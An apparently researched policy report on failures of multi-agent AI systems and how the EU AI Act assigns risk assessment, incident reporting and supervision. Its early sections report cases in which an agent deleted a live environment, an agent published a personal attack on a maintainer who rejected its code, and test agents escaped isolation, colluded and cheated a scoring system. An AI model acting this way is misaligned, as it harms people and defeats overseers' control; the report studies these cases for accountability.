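In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees also said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them. Engineers normally need a second person's approval for such changes, but the engineers involved did not need it. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer in this incident had broader permissions than expected. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

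The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Excessive permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Gizmodo makes a similar point, accepting that a person could have made the same mistake but noting that an AI agent made this one. Only one agent was involved, but on either account the cause lay in the combined system, because the harm required both an agent that attempted a drastic repair and permissions that allowed it.

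### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating autonomous agents. Shambaugh, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), explains that the project required a human who understood the changes to take part in any submission of new code. The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word personal attack on him.

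Shambaugh investigated the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his website, The Shamblog. The agent's activity record shows that it published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued day and night. This suggests that the agent was running autonomously, but doesn't prove that nobody told it to retaliate.

The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering or reviewing the attack. In a follow-up post, The Shamblog reproduces the operator's explanation and the agent's configuration file. The file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none to harm anyone. The agent may have written part of it, since OpenClaw's default settings invite an agent to edit the file. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack,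 and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are personal estimates based partly on claims that nobody could verify.

The operator had switched between several models from different companies, so no single model provider could see everything the agent was doing. That made supervision harder, but there is no evidence that the switching caused the attack. If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, the attack came from combining a combative configuration, the ability to publish and very little human oversight. If the operator directed the attack, the operator was the main cause, and the case shows how little effort it takes to harass someone using an agent.

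### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The strongest real-world evidence of interaction between agents comes from an incident in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike Amazon, OpenAI doesn't deny the AI's role. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it accepts that the models acted against the aims of their tasks and communicated through unauthorised channels.

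Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how AI agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the test, and they then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the results. They posted more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

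This fits the definition of collusion, since the agents cooperated where their developer had tried to keep them apart. Both the model and the interaction between agents contributed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to one research model that the company never intended to release. Testing one agent in proper isolation could have revealed a tendency to cheat, but not how its discoveries would spread to hundreds of others. An incident has no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage one agent could have done alone. The models were also running with reduced safeguards, which limits what the case implies about products on the market.

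### How often such failures happen

None of these experiments measures how often combined systems fail in ordinary use. To measure this, researchers would need to know how many agents are working, how often their tasks affect one another and how many failures follow. Benchmark designers set how often tasks affect one another when they select difficult cases.

If one in a hundred pairs of simultaneous coding tasks clashed like the contradictory pairs, and the rest were unaffected, parallel work by Claude Opus 4.8 agents would reduce the overall success rate by about half a percentage point. If one in five clashed, the reduction would be about nine points, and the benchmark is compatible with either figure.

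Public incidents can't fill this gap either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that some processes for reporting AI incidents remain underdeveloped. The known cases are also unusual. Shambaugh could recognise an AI agent and had a blog to reply on, and the Kiro outage became public through a newspaper's sources. Less visible failures, such as a misread CV, may never become public. Companies and journalists may also disagree on what counts as an AI failure. When the Financial Times linked AI-written code to several outages of Amazon's online shop in March 2026, Amazon replied that only one recent incident had involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

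### What tests of the whole system would find

Testing the assembled system would probably have revealed most of the faults described here, but the tests would have had to be quite different from one another.

| Failure | Test that would probably reveal it | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents produce incompatible halves | Run joint tests on the merged program | Clashes with changes that arrive later |
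| Agents use a private channel to favour themselves | Run the full team and record both messages and actions | Collusion that develops over weeks |
| A model refuses less often inside an agent | Repeat harmful requests through the finished agent | New attacks, tools or model versions |
| Kiro deletes a working environment | Give it faulty systems in a safe copy, with the same permissions | Permissions that differ from those on record |
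| An OpenClaw agent attacks a critic | Reject its work in a simulated project and see how it responds | Later edits to its own configuration |
| OpenAI's agents coordinate across test environments | Run many agents together under strict isolation | Routes out of isolation that nobody has foreseen |

For Kiro, a routine review of permissions would have taken less work than any test of the AI. System tests also carry risks of their own. In the incident in the last row, OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation.

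*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing a whole system over many rounds in the configuration people will use, because some failures take time to develop. Such testing may still miss failures if the test setting is too friendly. Anthropic's vending-machine agent had already been tested together with a second AI agent that acted as its chief executive. When the same combination served different customers at the Wall Street Journal, the vending-machine agent gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount.

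Agents from different companies are the hardest to test together. Testing a purchasing agent against a stand-in for the other company's agent would reveal a tendency to follow any rising price, but might not reveal how it reacts to one particular partner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations using agents should test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. It treats testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure as a joint responsibility of developers and deployers.

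## Who learns of a failure and who can act on it

Any test will miss some faults, which show up only in use. How much harm they do depends on how soon somebody notices them and whether a company or authority that can fix them finds out.

Suppose that in March 2028 the supplier of the hiring agent's database connector releases an update that makes it return an empty work history for applicants whose names contain letters such as ş or ł. The large model treats an empty history as no experience and ranks these applicants last. Over six weeks, each of the 40 employers using the agent turns down about five qualified applicants with Turkish or Polish names, or about 200 in all. None of them would have lost an interview if the model had flagged the empty field or if the connector had kept working.

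### Noticing the fault

The integrator has the best chance of noticing the fault. Article 72, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, requires it to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance "actively and systematically" throughout the agent's lifetime. If it counted the empty work histories before and after each connector update, it would find the fault within days. But it may need the employers' data to do so, and Article 72 says only that deployers "may" provide it. The monitoring also has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so an integrator might argue that counting complaints is enough.

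The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a template for the monitoring plan. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin.

An employer is less likely to see anything. It has five odd rejections among hundreds, and each rejected applicant knows of only one.

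### What counts as a serious incident

A "serious incident" triggers the reporting duties. Article 3 defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only the infringement of fundamental-rights obligations fits the hiring agent, because EU law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination in recruitment on grounds of ethnic origin.

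The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender and a lending model that rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods because it uses postcodes. The hiring agent resembles the lending model because it never uses ethnicity but still disadvantages particular groups.

However, the European Commission would limit reporting to infringements that interfere significantly with fundamental rights "on a large scale". This is a reasonable way to spare authorities reports that need no action, but it works badly when a fault does a little harm at each of many employers. If a fault leads to five rejections at each of forty companies, the 200 rejections together might look large-scale, but the five at any one company hardly would. An employer could therefore conclude in good faith that it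 has no serious incident to report, and the integrator would then never learn of the other cases from its customers.

The guidance may still change. The Commission published the draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* predicted that the final version would apply from 2 August 2026, but at the end of May 2026 the Commission's consultation page still had only the draft. Some of the draft's lists end in placeholders, and the Commission has put off explaining how these incident reports fit with those under data protection and cybersecurity law.

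### Who must report to whom

If the employer does recognise a serious incident, three companies may have to report it.

| Party | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer (Art. 26(5)) | It has identified a serious incident | The integrator first, then any importer or distributor and the national authority | Immediately; within 24 hours under the draft |
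| Integrator (Art. 73) | A causal link between the agent and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one | The authority of the country where the incident occurred | Immediately; at most 15 days in this case |
| Large model's provider (Art. 55; Code, Commitment 9) | It knows or reasonably suspects that its model's involvement led to the harm | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | At most 15 days in this case |
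| Smaller model's developer | None | Nobody | None |
| Connector's supplier | None under the AI Act | Nobody | None |

If the integrator doesn't answer the employer within 24 hours, the Commission would have the employer take over the integrator's reporting duties.

The time limits for the integrator and the model provider depend on the harm, and they differ in two places.

| Harm | Integrator (Art. 73) | Large model's provider (Code) |
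|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

A "widespread infringement" includes unlawful conduct by the same operator that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at once. If the forty employers are in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands, the integrator may therefore have two days to report instead of 15. It can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

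### The causal link

The integrator must report immediately once it has established a causal link "between the AI system and the serious incident", or a reasonable likelihood of one (quoted from RGPD's online copy of the provision, *Article 73*). The AI system here is the whole agent, so the integrator can't delay its report while it works out whether the model or the connector was at fault.

The European Commission proposes asking whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. An indirect link is enough. In its recruitment example, a system discards good candidates and the employer then considers only those who remain, so the employer's decision doesn't break the link. The Commission would exclude incidents that result from unexpected errors by users. Installing a routine update is neither unexpected nor an error, so this exclusion shouldn't help an integrator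 if the employers installed the connector update themselves.

By the same test, the large model was a cause along with the connector, because the applicants would have kept their places if the model had not treated blanks as inexperience. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) also covers indirect involvement and reasonable suspicion. But the provider can report the case only if it knows about it, and the evidence is in the integrator's logs. The Code's signatories must look for incidents in media reports, social media, research papers and databases, and must make it easy for downstream providers and users to report incidents to them, but Article 73 does not require the integrator to report to the model's provider.

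The duty to report incidents under Commitment 9 may be broader than the duty to assess risks beforehand. A bias that also occurs in weaker models may not count as a systemic risk, so the provider may never have had to look for it. But the Code's list of reportable harms includes infringements of fundamental rights and doesn't expressly require that they be systemic. On the wording alone, the provider would have to report an infringement caused by such a bias, though it could object that the whole chapter concerns systemic risk.

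The provider's first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the provider's response. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. By the final report, it must have included a root cause analysis and any related patterns found in monitoring, such as near misses. The European Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, so providers have one less reason to keep quiet.

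### Evidence and warnings

The integrator must investigate without delay. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before altering the agent in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission says such alterations can include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. The integrator can still fix the agent quickly, because it only has to give notice first.

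This rule doesn't bind the connector's supplier. If the supplier finds the bug and replaces the faulty version overnight, it may destroy the best evidence of what happened without breaking the AI Act. The large model's provider could do much the same by updating a model that runs on its own servers. A careful integrator would use the written agreement under Article 25 to require both companies to keep old versions and logs.

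The other companies that use the same parts also don't have to be warned by anyone. Commitment 9 doesn't apply to the smaller model's developer, and the Act doesn't require model providers to exchange incident reports with each other. The connector supplier has a reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it doesn't cover this bug because no attacker is involved. A competing hiring product with the same connector could keep rejecting applicants for months. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, and the Commission could pass on a warning, but the draft's passage on what the Commission does next is a single unfinished line that mentions an alert system.

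When a combined system is not high-risk, the only report of a failure may come from the model provider. If the household agent described earlier lets the pipes freeze and the floor floods, the agent's provider has no duty to report it under Article 73. The provider of any systemic-risk model the agent uses may have to report serious harm to property under the Code, but only if it learns of the harm.

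### When reporting starts

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III, but not Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73 and has applied since 2 August 2026. Read literally, Article 73 already requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. But the rule that makes recruitment systems high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so the duty probably has no effect on the hiring agent before then. In the meantime, only the model provider's reporting duty has any practical effect.

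An older agent may be exempt even after that, because a transitional rule exempts systems whose design doesn't change significantly. If the integrator had launched the agent in November 2027, a private employer could still be using it in March 2028, and neither company would have to report the 200 rejections. A bug fix or update in a bought-in connector would hardly count as a significant change in the agent's design.

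### Two supervisors

The Omnibus also changed how responsibility is divided between the AI Office and the national authorities. Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office has sole responsibility for general-purpose models, for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model, and for AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

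| Version of the hiring agent | Who supervises the agent's provider | Who supervises the large model |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator sells it, using another company's model | National authority | AI Office |
| The large model's own provider, or a sister company, sells it | AI Office | AI Office |
| It is part of a professional network that counts as a very large platform | AI Office | AI Office |

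The rule for systems from the same company has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in products under Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They also supervise deployers, unless the deployer is the system's provider or belongs to the same group. National authorities therefore supervise an ordinary employer in all three rows of the table.

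Article 75(1) refers to systems where "the model and the system are developed by the same provider", which doesn't fit agents with several models very well. If the integrator had developed the smaller model itself, and that model counted as general-purpose, the agent would run on one model from the integrator and one from another company. The wording doesn't settle who would supervise it. The AI Office should probably supervise the agent only if all the main models come from the provider's group. Otherwise a company could choose its supervisor by adding a small model of its own.

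Where the AI Office is the sole supervisor of a system, it can inspect premises, demand access to the system, order a company to keep data, fine it, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Providers of such systems send their incident reports to the AI Office, which must forward the relevant information to the authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Ireland and an employer in Poland uses the system, the information goes to the Irish authority. The Polish authority has to rely on the employer, or on the AI Office choosing to consult it.

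### When the model and the agent come from different companies

In the March 2028 case, the national authority supervises the integrator and the employers, while the AI Office supervises the large model. Neither supervises the connector's supplier as such. A company that only supplies a tool could probably also refuse to sign a written agreement under Article 25(4) without risking a fine. The Omnibus added fines for "providers and operators" that breach the rules on these agreements, but the Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, and such a company is none of these.

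The national authority can still order the integrator to make the agent query empty fields or to take the agent off the market. It must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies can obtain the documents they need through the authority, and an equality body could then help the rejected applicants under discrimination law.

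If the authority needs facts about the model that the integrator doesn't have, it must first make all appropriate efforts to get them itself. It can then ask the AI Office to enforce access under Article 75(3). The AI Office has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Signatories to the Code commit to answering the AI Office's requests within the period the Office sets. The authority can also ask the Commission, under Article 88(2), to use its powers over the model provider.

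If every party takes the maximum time allowed, the employer tells the integrator on day 1 and the integrator reports to the authority on day 16. The authority then has seven days, until day 23, to take appropriate measures. Even if it asked the AI Office for help on the day it received the report, the answer might not arrive until day 46. The authority would have to decide what to do about the agent before it knew how the model treats blank fields, and it would almost certainly direct its first measures at the integrator.

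The Omnibus added a seemingly faster route in Article 75(2a), which lets a national authority ask the AI Office to investigate a company and requires a reply within four months. The route covers only systems that the AI Office already supervises, so an authority cannot use it against a model provider whose customer built the agent.

### Complaints and expert alerts

The integrator, as a downstream provider, can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2) that a model provider has broken the Act. According to ai-act-law.eu, an online copy of the Act, the complaint must name the model provider's contact point, describe the facts and the provisions concerned, and explain why the conduct was an infringement. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened just before enforcement began, accepts complaints about Articles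 53 to 55.

A complaint would help if the large model's provider knew that its model misreads blanks and refused to say so when asked. If the provider had told the integrator everything it knew, there would be no infringement to complain about. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office promises to treat complaints confidentially. A small integrator may still hesitate, since the facts of the case could reveal its identity to a supplier it can't easily replace. An integrator can't use Article 89 to complain about the supplier of a tool.

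The last route is through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The AI Office can then use its investigative powers after informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Although one faulty hiring agent would not justify an alert, evidence that the same model penalises missing data in hiring, lending and insurance across Europe might. But Article 90 gives the panel no right to see the incident reports that would reveal such a pattern.

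### For and against the split

The strongest argument for two supervisors is that supervising models and supervising systems take different knowledge. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and having 27 countries examine each one separately would duplicate work and might produce different results. There are far more hiring systems, and judging them takes knowledge of national labour law, local languages and the employers themselves. In the Omnibus recitals, the legislature gives coherence and effectiveness as reasons for widening the AI Office's role, and existing sectoral supervision as a reason for the exceptions.

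Defenders can add that the national authority rarely needs to understand the model, because the integrator is responsible for the whole agent and the authority can order it to stop the discrimination whatever the technical cause. This is largely true for the forty employers in the example. But the order binds only that integrator, so it doesn't help applicants who encounter the same model and connector in a competing product.

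A second criticism is that the choice of supervisor depends on ownership instead of risk. Two hiring agents with identical models, tools and faults can have different supervisors because different companies sell them. There is a practical reason for this, since the AI Office already deals with the model's provider. But it adds a second supervisor when knowledge of the system is already divided between companies, not when one company knows everything.

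The third criticism concerns staff. The high-risk duties were postponed partly because of delays in setting up the national authorities, and EUbusiness noted in August 2026 that enforcement would depend on member states designating their authorities and giving them adequate resources. The Omnibus also increased the AI Office's work by giving it whole classes of systems to supervise. The new Article 64(3) provides for "adequate resources" for the Office, and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but neither gives a number and both are subject to the EU's budget procedure. The AI Office can at least recover its costs from companies that break the rules on the systems it supervises.

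### Enforcement since August 2026

Enforcement has started with the models, through the AI Office's August requests for information. Refusing a request is itself punishable by a fine, according to Stan.

Incident notifications are much harder to follow. Neither Article 55 nor Commitment 9 requires a provider or the AI Office to publish them, so companies may have reported incidents even if no reports are public. The Code sets a five-day reporting limit for events like the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Commitment 9 covers the "entire model lifecycle", but it doesn't expressly address a research model that its developer never meant to release. The AI Office could clarify this without naming any company.

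### Evidence that would show whether it works

The AI Office and the national authorities could publish yearly figures on how often authorities used Article 75(3), how long the answers took, and how often the information changed the outcome. For each incident involving a bought-in part, they could also record whether other users of that part received a warning and, if so, after how many days.

Authorities can also use the two reporting duties to estimate how many incidents go unreported. Where a high-risk system runs on another company's systemic-risk model, both companies may have to report the same incident. Suppose that in one year integrators report 60 such incidents, model providers report 40, and 12 appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12, or 200. The authorities would have heard of 88 of them and missed about 112. The real total would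 probably be higher, because an incident that makes the news is more likely to appear on both lists.

A joint exercise would test the whole arrangement before December 2027. The AI Office and two national authorities could ask volunteer companies to run a copy of a hiring agent on invented applicants, with a fault planted in its connector. One employer would be told of the fault, and the organisers would count the days until the integrator, the model's provider, both supervisors and a second integrator using the same connector learned of it. If the second integrator learned of it only by chance, the Commission would know that its unfinished alert system has to warn integrators in that position.

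## Six combined systems and who must answer for each

An integrator is still responsible for its own hiring agent even if it learns only by chance that a connector is faulty. In some other combined systems, nobody would be responsible even if everyone knew of the fault. The table below shows, for six systems, who must assess the risk beforehand, who must supply information, who must report a failure, and whom an authority can order to fix it. It covers only the AI Act, as it will apply to new products once the recruitment rules take effect on 2 December 2027.

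| System | Assess the risk | Supply information | Report a failure | Fix it on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent sold as a finished product | Integrator; large model's provider for systemic risks | Suppliers to the integrator; integrator to the employer | Employer, integrator and large model's provider | Integrator; large model's provider if it breaks its own duties |
| Office assistant that an employer turns to screening applicants, against the seller's terms | Employer | Probably nobody (disputed) | Employer | Employer |
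| Office agent that deletes records | Nobody, unless the risk is systemic | Model provider to the agent's seller | Usually nobody | Probably nobody (disputed) |
| Weaker models that together match a systemic-risk model | Nobody, for systemic risks | Model providers to the integrator, unless their models are exempt | Usually nobody | Nobody, unless the Commission designates one of the models |
| Hiring agent with a faulty open-source connector | Integrator | Model developers, but not the connector's developer | Employer and integrator | Integrator |
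| Agents of different companies that cause harm in a market | Nobody, unless the risk is systemic | Each model provider to its own customers | Usually nobody | Nobody, for the interaction |

A risk has an "owner" here if the Act obliges a company to assess it beforehand. The hiring agent's risk has an owner with or without the open-source connector. The repurposed office assistant's risk also has one, but that company may be unable to assess it. The risks from the other three systems have no owner under the Act, though other laws may apply to those systems.

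### How the provider can change

The company that sold a high-risk system is at first responsible for it as the provider. Under Article 25(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can take over the provider's duties in three ways.

| What the company does | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | A recruitment agency resells the hiring agent under its own brand | The agency becomes the provider, though the two companies may divide the duties differently by contract |
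| Substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk | An employer adds video analysis to the hiring agent | The employer becomes the provider of what counts as a new system |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | An employer makes an office assistant rank applicants | The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system |

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, though it may have to help the new one under Article 25(2).

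A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses it for internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that assesses candidates from video recordings. Unless the vendor planned for these changes in its assessment, they are probably substantial, and the retailer becomes the provider.

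It is less clear what happens if the retailer only applies the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's own settings page. Any of these could change who gets an interview. Much depends on how many such changes the vendor foresaw in its first assessment, and CERRE points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs the vendor more but leaves customers free to adjust the product, while after a narrow one a customer may become a provider by changing a setting.

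CERRE warns against defining "substantial modification" so broadly that companies stop improving their systems for fear of new duties. It suggests the AI Office could instead consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

### Risks with an owner

The finished hiring agent is the clearest case. The integrator sells it for recruitment, so the integrator must assess the two models and the connector together. If the integrator later replaces the large model with a newer version, lawyers may disagree about whether the agent needs a new conformity assessment. The integrator is the provider either way, so the answer affects how much work it has to do.

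Employers can now help more with checking for discrimination, which often requires sensitive data such as applicants' ethnic origin. The Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a special legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extended that basis, under strict safeguards, to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. An employer that suspects that its agent marks down people with Turkish names can therefore use such data to test for this itself where strictly necessary.

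Now suppose the integrator uses a free open-source connector with a bug that keeps only the first of an applicant's two surnames, so the agent sometimes writes one Spanish applicant's score into another's record. The integrator has the same duties as before. The connector's developer doesn't have to sign an agreement under Article 25(4), report the error or obey an order to correct it.

Even so, the integrator is fairly well equipped to deal with this fault if it employs someone who can work on the code. It can read the code, reproduce the error and repair its own copy the same day, whereas with a paid connector it might have to wait for the supplier.

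Lawyers could disagree about which connectors are free enough for the exemption. Article 25(4) mentions only a free and open-source licence, but recital 103 says that monetised components shouldn't benefit from the Act's open-source exceptions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret that recital for models. They treat a model as monetised if users must buy support to get access, or if it can be used only on the provider's own website and that site carries paid advertising. Optional paid support doesn't count. If the same approach applies to tools, a company that offers optional paid support for its free connector stays exempt, but one that requires a paid account doesn't.

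The bug may also affect other companies' products. Schnurr notes that Article 73 doesn't require suppliers to help investigate a serious incident, so any such duty must come from Article 25(4), which exempts this developer. Schnurr suggests an industry database of AI incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity. One entry about the surname bug could warn every company that uses the connector, including sellers of products outside the high-risk class, who have no duty to look for it.

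### An owner without the means

Suppose the seller of an office assistant clearly rules out use for recruitment in its contract, instructions and advertising, but an employer writes a standard prompt that makes the assistant rank CVs and tells its recruiters to use it. Under Article 25(1)(c), the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE reaches the same result for a company that uses a prepared template to send CVs and a job description to a general-purpose system and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has changed the system's purpose without changing it technically.

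An employer that ignores the exclusion has only a weak argument that it is misusing the assistant and can't modify its intended purpose. The argument relies on the Act's definition of intended purpose as the use the provider specifies. But Article 25(1) expressly includes deployers, who can rarely rewrite the seller's instructions, so the rule would hardly ever apply to them if only the seller's documents counted.

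It is harder to say how much use of an assistant turns a deployer into a provider. CERRE describes HR staff who rank candidates themselves but ask the assistant to summarise CVs and, in some cases, to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. In another example, university teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the answers by hand. CERRE finds the legal position unclear in both cases and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

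For recruitment, the sensible test seems to be whether the output affects who gets considered. An employer probably becomes a provider if a comparison determines which CVs the recruiter opens, but probably not if the recruiter reads a summary alongside the full CV.

An agent can also start screening applicants without anyone planning it. If a manager tells the assistant to fill a vacancy by Friday, it may open the applications, rank them and draft the invitations. CERRE thinks Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour. Here one can still argue that the manager set the purpose, since filling a vacancy means choosing someone. That argument fails if the manager only asked the assistant to clear an inbox that happened to contain applications. The European Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 should address this situation.

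Once the employer is the provider, it must assess the assistant, document it, declare that it conforms to the Act and register it. The employer knows its vacancies and applicants but very little about the assistant's design. Article 25(2) does not require the seller to help, because the seller ruled out high-risk use.

The employer could try two other arguments to get information. First, Article 25(4) has no exception for sellers that ruled out high-risk use, although CERRE considers it unclear whether such a seller must still cooperate when its system becomes part of a high-risk one. This argument is stronger if the employer built a screening tool around the assistant, because if recruiters type directly into the assistant, it is the whole system and not a component. Second, the employer could ask the model's provider for the Annex XII documentation. Article 53 refers to system providers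 who "intend to integrate" the model, and here the seller integrated it. But the employer can reply that it is now a system provider itself, and that the documentation exists to help system providers comply.

If the assistant discriminates, the employer must report the incident, and the national authority can order the employer to act. The employer can stop using the assistant or change its prompt, but it can't retrain the model or redesign the product. Stopping is enough to protect later applicants, though a well-advised employer would probably never have used the assistant in the first place.

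The greater danger is that an employer becomes a provider without knowing it. It won't carry out the assessment or register the system, so the authority is unlikely to find out. The seller may not find out either. According to CERRE, a company that modifies a system has no apparent duty to tell the original provider, and a seller with many customers may be unable to monitor what they all do.

This assumes that the seller meant its exclusion. If the seller advertised the assistant for recruitment, it would be high-risk from the start under the Commission's draft guidelines. The seller would then be the provider, and it has the technical knowledge the employer lacks.

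### Deleted records

Suppose a housing company gives an office agent permission to tidy its shared folders. The agent finds 3,000 duplicate files and deletes the originals along with the copies. As with Amazon's Kiro, the damage required both broad permissions and a bad decision by the agent. The seller has consistently excluded high-risk uses, so nobody has to do an Article 9 assessment.

The seller is still entitled to the Annex XII documentation unless the model is exempt, but the Act doesn't require the seller to pass any of it on to the housing company. Both companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and the transparency duties covered by the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) may apply too. These literacy and transparency rules concern what people know about AI and don't govern what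 an agent may delete.

The reporting duty in Article 73 doesn't apply. Schnurr points out, however, that the EU's general market surveillance rules cover AI systems in every risk class. On Schnurr's reading, a provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty would therefore depend on what the agent deleted. It could cover the loss of gas boiler inspection records, which might endanger tenants, but not the loss of old parking permits. It would also arise only once the seller learned of the loss.

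It is uncertain whether an authority could order the seller to change the agent. Article 79 lets national authorities examine a system that presents such a risk and require corrections if it breaks the Act. Article 82 lets them act against a high-risk system that complies but is still dangerous. Neither article lets them order changes to an agent that is not high-risk and meets its few duties. An authority could try to use its general powers over dangerous products, but the seller could reply that the AI Act's own procedure takes precedence.

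Data protection law fills much of this gap if the files contain personal data. The housing company must protect this data against accidental loss and be able to restore it. If the deletion puts people at risk, the company must also notify the data protection authority. If the agent deletes only engineering drawings, the housing company bears the loss unless its contract with the seller provides otherwise.

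### Weaker models that match a stronger one

Suppose a company sells a research assistant for software engineers that contains three models from different developers. One plans the work, one writes code and one searches programs for security flaws. Each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, below the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Suppose also that together they can find and exploit flaws as well as the most advanced single models.

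None of the three developers has to assess systemic risks, and neither does the integrator, whose system isn't high-risk. The integrator would have duties as a model provider only if its work had produced a new model.

The Act doesn't say when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act leaves open both who is responsible for a modified model and which modifications create a new one. The European Commission tried to settle this in its guidelines on general-purpose models. Under them, the modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

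The Commission chose a relative threshold so as to treat large and small models alike. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Retraining normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so that number cancels out:

modification computation / original computation ≈ new training examples / original training examples

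Roughly, then, the rule makes a company a provider if it retrains a model on more than a third as much data as the original developer used. For each model in the research assistant, the limit is 2 × 10^24 operations.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit becomes one third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model. If the developers of these three models kept their figures secret and nobody could estimate them, the integrator would reach the limit with about one sixtieth of the retraining otherwise allowed. Integrators therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure before they start.

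A modifier that becomes a provider usually only has to document its changes. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the modifier takes on the Article 55 duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification will change the systemic risk.

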